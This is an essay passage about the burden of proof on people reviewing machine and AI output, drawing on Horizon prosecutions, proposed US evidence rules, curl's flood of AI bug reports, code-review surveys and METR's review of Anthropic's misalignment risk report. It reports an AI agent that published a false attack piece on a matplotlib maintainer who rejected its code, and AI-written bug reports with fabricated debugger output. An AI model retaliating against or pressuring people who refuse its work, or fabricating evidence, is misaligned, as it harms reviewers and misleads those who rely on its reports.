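In all three settings, recipients do most of the reading at their own expense, so senders have little reason to be brief. The patent office has done the most to change this, and its power to refuse material is also the easiest to use. The USPTO's *Quick Reference Guide to the Information Disclosure Statement (IDS) Size Fee* says that a list without the required payment or statement will be "placed in the file but not considered". A clerk can check for both without opening the references. In Mills's case, by contrast, the judge expected specific examples of what was wrong with the documents, and finding those required reading them.

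The engineer has more formal power to refuse than any of these readers. The agency must consider what it receives, and a litigant needs the other side's documents to prove his case, but the engineer can send the whole file back while the old software keeps running. If her colleagues expect her to answer every point, though, her position is closer to the agency's.

### Where the comparison with AI review breaks down

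Litigants are adversaries with lawyers, and they can complain to a judge who doesn't need to read the documents himself. The engineer reviewing the agent's work may have nobody to complain to, is more likely to be on good terms with the people who submitted it, and may want the new software as much as they do.

The documents in a lawsuit also existed before anyone asked for them, so sorting them takes the sender time and money. Flynn could therefore at least argue that the work would be oppressive, and courts hesitate to demand too much of it. An agent writes most of its justification specifically for the review, and can reorganise 60 pages around the engineer's questions in minutes. A hospital can therefore reasonably demand much more order from an agent than Rule 34 requires of a litigant. The agent's labels might still be wrong. A lawyer who mislabels a box has to answer to the judge,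 but an agent has no comparable reason to be careful.

For the same reason, a penalty like Flynn's would have no effect on an agent, which has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose. But the people who submit its work have budgets. If the hospital charged them $75 an hour for the engineer's time, they would pay $1,500 for the 20 hours she needs to check all 200 claims in a file that cost less than two dollars to write. They would have a reason to ask for a shorter file. They might also leave out an awkward test result to save money, so the hospital would still need some penalty for omissions, but that penalty could easily bring back the long lists, as it did in the patent system.

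A developer could instead penalise length during training, which is probably the closest thing to fining the agent itself. But Clark and colleagues' experiment suggests that the agent might then write more compact text that is no quicker to check.

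## What happens when a machine's output is presumed correct?

If a rule treats a machine's output as correct until someone gives evidence against it, a proponent can shift the burden of proof onto a reviewer with one printed figure rather than 60 pages. English criminal courts have applied such a rule to computers since 2000, and hundreds of people found it hard to overcome.

### From proof to presumption

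The law used to put the burden of proof on the party relying on the computer. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reprinted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), kept a computer-produced document out of court unless that party met two conditions. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate, and that the computer had either been operating properly or had only faults that didn't affect the document.

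In July 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was reviewing the rule. According to the Law Gazette, the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote to the Commission, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asking for a presumption that the machine was in working order. The Post Office expected to need its computerised accounts to prosecute subpostmasters, the people who run its local branches.

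In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing the requirement to prove that a computer was working properly before its records could be used as evidence, and Parliament agreed in 1999. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. There were good reasons for the change. Computer records were appearing in more and more cases, most were accurate, and proving this each time took work that rarely made a difference.

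The Law Commission also saw the danger. It asked how a defendant could produce evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine", as quoted in *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze. The Commission expected courts to require very little evidence from a defendant who could not be expected to produce more. It thought nobody would be convicted merely for failing to provide evidence of a malfunction that they were in no position to obtain.

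### Why the subpostmasters could not answer

From 1999, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters when Horizon, its new accounting system, showed money missing from their branches. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting, many on the basis of Horizon data. Some went to prison, and others paid fines or lost property. A group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused such shortfalls. Appeal courts then quashed more than 70 convictions, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

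In theory, the presumption was easy to rebut. A defendant only had to show that the software might not have been working, and the prosecution then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was. The burden of persuasion therefore stayed with the prosecution, and the defendant had only a light burden of production.

But subpostmasters didn't have the records of Horizon's errors that would have met this burden. They couldn't see the bugs from their branches, because the effects could look like normal behaviour. As Bentham's Gaze explains, a person in this position doesn't know which documents might reveal an error, so she can't ask for them. Earlier challenges to Horizon failed for this reason, and the cost of losing a lawsuit deterred others.

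A subpostmaster could still deny taking the money. The Law Commission's reasoning suggests that her denial should sometimes have been enough, since she had nothing else to offer. But a thief would also deny it, and a court that presumed the accounts correct had little reason to believe her.

The presumption also concerned the reliability of computers in general, but a court needs to know how often a shortfall like the one before it comes from a bug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches submit accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 12, then half the people facing an unexplained shortfall are innocent, even though the software gets 99.99 percent of the accounts right.

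The presumption was only one cause of the scandal. A reader pointed out in a comment under the briefing that prosecutors already had a duty to reveal material that could help the defence, and that the Post Office failed in this duty. If it had disclosed what it knew about Horizon's faults, many defendants could probably have rebutted the presumption. But the presumption made this failure easier, because a prosecutor that could win without examining the error records had no reason of its own to do so.

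### Proving that a system is well run

Bringing back section 69 would not solve the problem. Section 69 treated whether a computer was operating properly as a yes-or-no question, but every large program contains bugs, and most of them don't affect the figure in dispute. The briefing instead proposes a two-stage procedure, following an approach that the barrister Paul Marshall and others recommended. The procedure would apply when someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds and the evidence matters to the outcome.

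The party relying on the computer would first make a proportionate search for documents about how the system is run. These include records of known bugs and what was done about them, audit reports, the security standards the operator follows, and evidence that it handles error reports and software changes properly. Someone with suitable authority and knowledge would have to confirm that the search was adequate, and there would have to be some assurance that nobody had tampered with the evidence. A detailed examination would follow only if records were missing or inadequate, or if they showed poor management, a worrying number of bugs or a specific error that might explain the disputed result.

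This requires the system's owner to disclose material it should already have, and makes bad record-keeping count against the owner instead of the defendant. If the Post Office had complied, it would have helped the subpostmasters a great deal. The weak point is the requirement of reasonable grounds. A court that demanded technical grounds would recreate the old problem, so an unexplained shortfall and a plausible denial would have to be enough. A list of known bugs also omits any that nobody has found, and an owner could hand over every error report unsorted, making the relevant ones hard to find.

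The British government asked for views on reforming the presumption in January 2025. It accepted that Horizon had exposed the presumption's limits, but worried about how any change would affect the criminal justice system. Computer evidence now appears in many fraud and sexual offence cases and in high-volume prosecutions such as driving offences. If each of these cases required a hearing about software, trials would take much longer.

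The Ministry of Justice suggested changing the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer, told the Law Gazette that this line might be tricky to draw, because even a simple-looking device may contain software. A breathalyser, for example, has to convert a sensor's signal into a number. British police can use only officially approved models to obtain evidence, and that approval is a better reason to trust the reading than the idea that the device merely records it.

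By early 2026, reformers had turned to the Victims and Courts Bill. A page by the law reform charity JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, describes an amendment that would have set admissibility requirements for computer evidence in criminal cases. When the House of Lords debated the issue on 10 March, supporters expected the government to respond through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that they welcomed this but were not satisfied. Lord Beamish suspected that ministers had put the wider reform in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a glitch would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

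Her question is a good test of any procedural change. The presumption was still law at the time of the debate, and a procedural rule could leave it in place while giving defendants the records they need to rebut it. But a rule that only required defendants to raise their doubts earlier would help them very little. Keir Starmer's government, which had asked for views on reform, left office in 2026, so broader change now depends on its successor.

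The Post Office, meanwhile, was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an older accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks. Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised the problem, the Post Office said it held no information about Capture. He said campaigners had pieced together the details themselves.

### An American rule that starts with the proponent

US federal courts have a different gap. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony is based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied, but AI output can reach a jury without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

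The committee's proposed Rule 707 would stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 in this way. The version it published in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it more likely than not met those requirements. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a disease. Output from simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt.

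The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, many of them critical. Lawyers for injured plaintiffs feared that the term "machine-generated" would cover location data and security footage, which courts now admit routinely. Others objected that the rule would do nothing about deepfakes, because it applies only when a party admits that a machine produced the evidence. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 was already sufficient. Critics also warned that the rule would favour the richer side, because experts on complex AI systems are expensive.

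That last criticism shows a limit of placing the burden of proof on the proponent. In the Horizon cases, the proponent was a large institution with its own lawyers and access to the software's makers. A poor defendant who offers an AI analysis in his defence would also be a proponent under Rule 707, but he might have no access to the system's records.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raises a different concern, that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. It might invite parties to try to get AI output admitted without an expert by describing how to do so. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. She is right that the rule would add a requirement where there may be none now, though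 lawyers might still read it as permission.

The committee's revised draft of May 2026 responds to several of these points. It covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

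The explanatory note to the draft lists what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the training data represents the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
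- whether the opposing party has been told enough about how and why it works

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the party relying on that result should usually be found not to have met the burden of proof, unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and show that it has a low error rate.

A similar rule at the hospital would require the proponent to show that the tests resembled the conditions in which the hospital will use the software, which include treating infants. The engineer would not have to discover for herself that the tests leave infants out.

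Even so, AI evidence admitted under the rule would not be easy to challenge at trial, because the other side can't cross-examine a program. The note therefore suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

In May, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment, and in June the body that oversees it left the rule for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

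### What happened in October

The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and Rule 901(c), a separate draft rule on deepfakes, are necessary and, if so, how to write them.

The meeting took place in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Rule 901(c) was still a working draft that the committee had not approved, and neither rule is in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

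Unlike Rule 707, the deepfake draft puts the first burden on the party challenging the evidence. A party who says a recording is fake would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. Only then would the party offering the recording have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. This protects courts from people who dismiss inconvenient videos as deepfakes, which is easy to do without evidence. In an early 2026 survey, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded had encountered a deepfake challenge.

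But the challenger could face the same difficulty as the subpostmasters. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested a list of facts that could support a challenge, such as inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa notes that at least six of the eight items concern the file's history and surroundings, not what a person can see or hear in it. The party offering the recording will often control the records of that history. Capra's list does treat some gaps as evidence in themselves, such as a missing original when a party offers only a copy. This is an improvement on the Horizon cases, where missing records hurt the person who had never had them.

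### Presuming that the machine is wrong

One proposal in American legal scholarship would reverse the English rule with a rebuttable presumption of AI *malfunction*. Courts would presume that an advanced AI system was flawed or biased if it was opaque and used to make consequential decisions about individuals. Its developer or vendor could rebut this by explaining how the system reached its decisions.

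The proposal applies this to discrimination claims. Suppose an opaque program rejects a job applicant, who suspects that it screens out older people. To prove this, she would need to know how it scored other applicants, but the employer or vendor has that information. Under the presumption, the employer or vendor would have to show that the program did not discriminate, or risk losing the case.

The best argument for presuming a machine's output wrong until it is shown to be correct is that the party with the records can rebut that presumption if it is mistaken, while the applicant usually cannot rebut a presumption that the output is correct.

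The proposal's appeal to common sense and probability is less convincing. An opaque program may well contain some flaw, but that doesn't mean the flaw caused this particular rejection. This is the reverse of the Horizon example. A program that wrongly rejects one applicant in 50 is a serious problem for an employer with thousands of applicants, yet most of the people it rejects may have been unsuitable. The presumption makes more sense as a way to get the records opened than as a finding about the individual decision.

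It might also do less than its supporters hope if vendors could satisfy it with any fluent explanation, even one that doesn't describe what produced the decision. Rule 707's draft note is stricter because it calls for validation and access for independent evaluators.

### When disagreeing with the machine needs an excuse

Courts state their presumptions openly, but an employer can create a presumption that a machine is correct without writing it down, by holding staff accountable for disagreeing with the machine but not for agreeing with it.

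*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested how jurors might treat doctors who disagree with AI. About 1,300 US adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

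In the brain bleed case, 73 percent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. The figure was 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 56 percent when there was no AI. For lung cancer, the corresponding figures were 79, 64 and 65 percent. Participants were therefore considerably more likely to blame the radiologist if she had overruled an AI that was right, but she got little or no protection from an AI that had missed the same finding. Telling participants about the AI's error rates tended to make them more lenient.

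Some of the extra blame is reasonable, because a warning is a reason to look again. But juries see only the cases in which the reviewer was wrong to overrule the AI. Suppose a radiologist is 98 percent sure that an AI's warning is a false alarm. If she overrules 100 such warnings, she spares about 98 patients a needless follow-up, and nobody sues her over those. If the other two cases lead to lawsuits, jurors will be more inclined to blame her than if no AI had been involved. She may therefore order the follow-up every time, even though she trusts her own judgement more than the AI's.

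The participants were not real jurors and did not deliberate. Every warning the AI gave was also correct, so the experiment didn't test how people would judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient through unnecessary treatment. If jurors blamed her as much for that, the pressure to agree with the AI would be weaker.

The hospital's engineer could face a similar risk. If she refuses a change, and a fault in the old software later harms a patient, the file will contain the agent's written warning about that fault. In the cost model, this is a further disadvantage of refusing, even if she had good reason to be unconvinced at the time.

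Managers can apply the pressure more directly. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported an example in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (STAT, 2023). UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm to estimate how long older patients would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. NaviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the estimates, and later within 1 percent. Former employees said people who missed the target risked being disciplined or fired. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

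Both accounts could be literally true, because a person made each decision and the algorithm only supplied a number. But a 1 percent margin leaves case managers little discretion. Across 50 patients with estimated stays of 20 days each, it allows ten extra days in total. A case manager who thought that two of those patients each needed another week would exceed the limit.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed denials of care won more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the first figure doesn't mean 90 percent of all denials were wrong. But if the second figure is roughly right, almost every denial stood because nobody contested it.

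A target like naviHealth's also makes the algorithm look better than it is. If case managers end care close to the predicted day, the recorded lengths of stay will roughly match the predictions, whether or not patients were well enough to leave. The same could happen at the hospital if a manager tracked how often the engineer refused the agent's changes and asked her to explain a high number. She would refuse less often, and the manager might take the rising approval rate as evidence that the agent's work was sound.

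## Where do reviewers already face this?

People who maintain free software, referee scientific papers or examine AI developers' safety claims already work under pressures like those on the hospital's engineer. Some receive too many submissions, and others receive submissions that are too long. For others, the consequences of saying no are too severe. These causes are separate in the cost model, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

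### Security reports that took hours to dismiss

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with up to 30 billion installations by its developers' estimate. Anyone can report a security flaw in it. The reporter is the proponent, because he is asking the project's security team to accept that the flaw is real. From 2019 the project paid for genuine reports, most recently from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

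By July 2025, curl's bug bounty had turned up 81 real flaws, but only about 5 percent of that year's reports were genuine. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, classed about 20 percent of the year's reports as "AI slop", worthless reports written by AI. The project was receiving only about two reports a week, but each one occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of those people might have only three hours a week for curl.

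Polished reports took especially long to dismiss. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 about curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It included demonstration code, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. But the report looked credible, and Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

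Asking questions didn't help much either. The person who sent the report often pasted the question into a chatbot and replied with another long answer full of apologies.

The default outcome also made refusal harder for curl's team than it is at the hospital. An engineer there who does nothing keeps software that she knows fairly well, but if curl's team ignores a report, billions of devices may keep a hole that attackers can use. A reviewer in that position can't safely say "I'm not persuaded" and move on, even though the reporter is making the claim.

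### Remedies that failed

Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. He made reporters declare on a form whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Low reputation scores on HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, failed for the same reason. Public shaming worked a little. He also considered charging a fee that genuine reporters would get back, but thought it hostile for an open project and a nuisance to administer.

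These remedies worked only if reporters were honest or had something to lose. Many reporters also sincerely believed they had found a flaw, so the threat of punishment gave them little reason to stop.

By early 2026, Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was real, compared with one in six in earlier years. The project ended the bounty at the end of January. A few days later, he wrote that the early data suggested ending it might not make much difference.

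In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the bad reports had been practically gone since spring. It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty contributed, because AI models were improving at the same time. When he asked other projects, people from more than 20 of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same rise in good reports. Those projects hadn't all recently stopped paying for reports, so better tools probably explain much of the change.

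### Reports that were true

AI-assisted reports had already been useful when people with the right skills checked them. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a huge list of possible faults he had found with AI tools. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison quotes Stenberg calling them "truly awesome findings" after making 22 fixes, with more than twice as many issues still to examine. The security firm Aisle later found 35 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed and published, more than any other group or individual. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits both the firm's tools and the skilled people behind them.

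Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent of them were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Because the confirmation rate had also tripled, curl had about six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. To let the team rest, curl stopped accepting reports on 1 July and planned to reopen on 3 August, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026). By late October, about ten reports were arriving every day.

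Better reports take longer to handle. Stenberg put the work at hours to days per issue in his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The team can close a false report as soon as its main claim fails. If the claim is true, they have to work out whether the fault is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, which depends on whether anyone could realistically exploit it. AI tools are good at finding faults but often misjudge which ones are vulnerabilities.

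A batch from Anthropic shows the difference. In November its scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers decided:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described real bugs but only five described vulnerabilities, although curl had recently raised its threshold for counting a minor fault as a vulnerability. The "completely wrong" report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who checked 20 of the 45 at random would have missed that report more than half the time, and would have found that most of the others described real faults.

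### Which of the three causes hurt curl?

Stenberg complains that the reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, even when the problem is simple. He would like each one to begin with a short paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now tells reporters not to paste in massive AI-generated explanations. Shorter reports would still leave much of the work, because somebody would have to decide whether the fault could hurt anyone. Good reports also often contain code that triggers the fault, which saves the team time.

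The number of reports is now the larger problem. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security products. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Contrast assumed that each finding would take half an hour to review, so reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Because this relies on a vendor's assumption, it only illustrates how large the gap can be.

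Dismissing reports has drawbacks too. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the curl team considered dismissing all minor vulnerabilities but decided against it because the CVE programme gives every publicly known vulnerability a number. If curl refused a number for a real vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and somebody else would issue one. Some of the developers also sell support for curl, and their customers pay for secure releases.

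Since 26 October the project has handled minor and moderate reports in public, where outsiders can help assess them. A maintainer who sees no security risk in a fault labels it an ordinary bug. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) says the team can reconsider if someone objects with "a reasonable and convincing argument". The objector now bears the burden of production, and the maintainers can dismiss a claim without first persuading the person who made it.

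This has made it easier to say no, but it has not reduced the number of reports. In his weekly email *Daniel's week* (21 November 2026), Stenberg wrote that none of eight new reports was a vulnerability and called downgrading them "friction free". Two weeks later Anthropic's service sent another 25 minor findings, and Stenberg announced in his 5 December 2026 email that the team would leave them until after its next release.

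### Code that an AI wrote

Reviewers of AI-written code say they have become stricter. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing pull requests, the usual way programmers propose changes to shared code. About 78 percent had reviewed at least ten pull requests written largely by AI. Each person answered the same or closely matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

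For AI-written changes, 61.1 percent said they required more evidence, 27.6 percent about the same and 11.3 percent less. One question described a change with one part that seemed "probably not wrong" but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time, which is very close to asking who has the burden of persuasion.

| What the reviewer would typically do | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
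| Block it until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence first | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the others said it varied. So about one respondent in 18 would let the proponent of AI-written code win while doubt remained, compared with one in five for human-written code.

They also described relying less on what the proponent provides when a change was written by AI. For human-written changes, 41.0 percent most often felt ready to approve when tests covered the risky behaviour. For AI-written changes this fell to 23.8 percent, while the share who wanted to reason through all the critical cases themselves rose from 28.5 to 55.2 percent. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," referring to large language models, the type of AI that writes such code.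 This is a sensible reaction to evidence that takes little effort to produce, but it leaves more of the checking to the reviewer. About a fifth said they would rewrite some of the difficult logic themselves to check it, compared with 11 percent for human-written code.

Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned code that ignored the project's context or constraints, nearly 30 percent mentioned that nobody could explain or answer for the change, and 26.6 percent mentioned the number or size of the changes. A shorter pull request would help with the last complaint but not necessarily with the other two. The survey did not cover how hard reviewers find it to reject a change, which may be easier with an AI's change when no colleague has spent a week on it.

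These answers show what reviewers think they do. People who answer matched questions about human and AI authors may exaggerate the difference, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually careful. Other studies that Rahman and colleagues cite are less reassuring. In an experiment with 385 developers, Singh and colleagues found that labelling a change as human-written or AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. A reviewer who intends to block whatever she can't verify may still approve a complicated change because it looks fine. Studies of real projects have also found that many changes by AI agents receive no human review.

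### An agent that attacked the person who refused

Refusing even one small contribution from an AI agent can expose a reviewer to public criticism. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 involving Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement. Shambaugh recognised it as the work of an AI agent and closed it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

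The post ran to about 1,100 words, named Shambaugh and contained false claims about him. He understood it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. His follow-up account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), describes how he spent hours that same day on a public reply, so that people searching for his name would find his side. He thought he had been unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and kept little personal information online. Someone else might have thought that a dangerous person was obsessed with them.

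The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI act for long periods with little supervision. Its activity records show that it published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. About a week after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* (2026) quotes the operator as calling the project "a social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. When the agent mentioned comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running for days.

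The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when that instruction was added. The file contained no instruction to harm anyone.

Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was only pretending to be an AI. His reasons for the first figure include the speed and style of the work and an apology the agent posted later. He notes that the result for him was the same in each case.

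Closing the pull request was easy and all of the trouble came afterwards, so the number and length of submissions don't explain this case. Such attacks may remain rare, but they could still affect how reviewers behave. If one refusal in 100 led to five hours of trouble, the average would be only three minutes per refusal. But a volunteer who has read about Shambaugh may worry more about the five hours, and could avoid the risk by accepting a speed improvement that looks harmless.

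People who submit an agent's work normally have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to restrain the agent. This operator was anonymous and could abandon the account without losing anything. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators responsible for them. Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues seemed to want something similar. Unclear ownership was twice as likely to make them stop reviewing a change written by AI (29.3 percent) as one written by a human (14.6 percent).

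### More papers than reviewers have time for

At scientific conferences, the main problem is the number of submissions. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had about 21,600 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and about 20,500 reviewers, according to its organisers. If each paper gets four reviews, reviewers have to write about 86,000, an average of more than four each, within a few weeks.

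Length matters less, because the conference limits the main text of a paper to nine pages and reviewers don't have to read the appendices. About three-quarters of the submissions were unsuccessful, so nobody would think a reviewer stubborn for recommending rejection. She has to give reasons and consider the authors' reply, but the authors know they have to persuade her.

A reviewer with too many papers can still judge them by how convincing they look. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, a paper from January 2026, argues that this can gradually shift authors' effort from making sure their results are true to making their papers look convincing. When claims multiply faster than reviewers can check them, and real improvements become hard to distinguish from noise, review scores depend more on appearances, so authors gain more by improving those. The paper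 derives this from a simple mathematical model in which reviewers occasionally check a claim thoroughly and otherwise rely on superficial signs. The shift can begin while a conference's decisions still look reliable.

The paper concludes that AI tools for peer review should help people check claims and leave evidence that others can inspect. A tool that imitates human reviews or predicts their scores would process more papers, but it could reward the same superficial signs. This is a good argument about what to aim for, though the model doesn't show how close any real conference is to that point.

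### Safety cases that nobody read properly

Industries other than AI have long written safety cases, which set out arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

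Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in general for being long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail. He thought some of the bulk was there to justify the invoice and to give a report a "thud factor", the impression it makes when it lands on a desk. For the Nimrod, the contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards it identified "open", meaning unresolved. The officials who accepted the work had not read the reports carefully enough.

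The reviewers had only one safety case to review, but its length probably made the unfinished work easier to miss. The people involved also had little inclination to look for it, because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to complete, and refusing it would have delayed a project that everyone expected to end well.

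### What AI developers show to outsiders

AI developers now make similar claims about their own models. In a risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). The burden was on Anthropic to show that the risk was low, so METR did not have to show that it was high.

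METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These judgements are consistent because it takes less evidence to show that a claim is probably true than to justify confidence in it. METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous, a reason that will weaken as they improve. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

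The main difficulty here seems to have been missing evidence rather than the number or length of submissions. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and after seeing them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could have read the whole public version carefully and still come away with too favourable an impression.

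Refusing may be risky for an evaluator too, because the company it criticises controls its access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described its terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

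Both companies have legitimate secrets, so some redaction is reasonable. But it gives the proponent some control over which evidence the public sees, and readers can't judge whether a missing passage matters. They depend on the evaluator being free to tell them when what they can't see weakens the case, as METR did in October.

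## Can a second AI do the objecting?

METR looks for weaknesses in an AI developer's evidence on behalf of people who can't examine it themselves, but few reviewers have such help. The hospital's engineer has to build the case against the change alone. A second AI could build it for her at a few cents a page, and in theory its objections could spare her most of the reading.

### One disputed claim instead of 200

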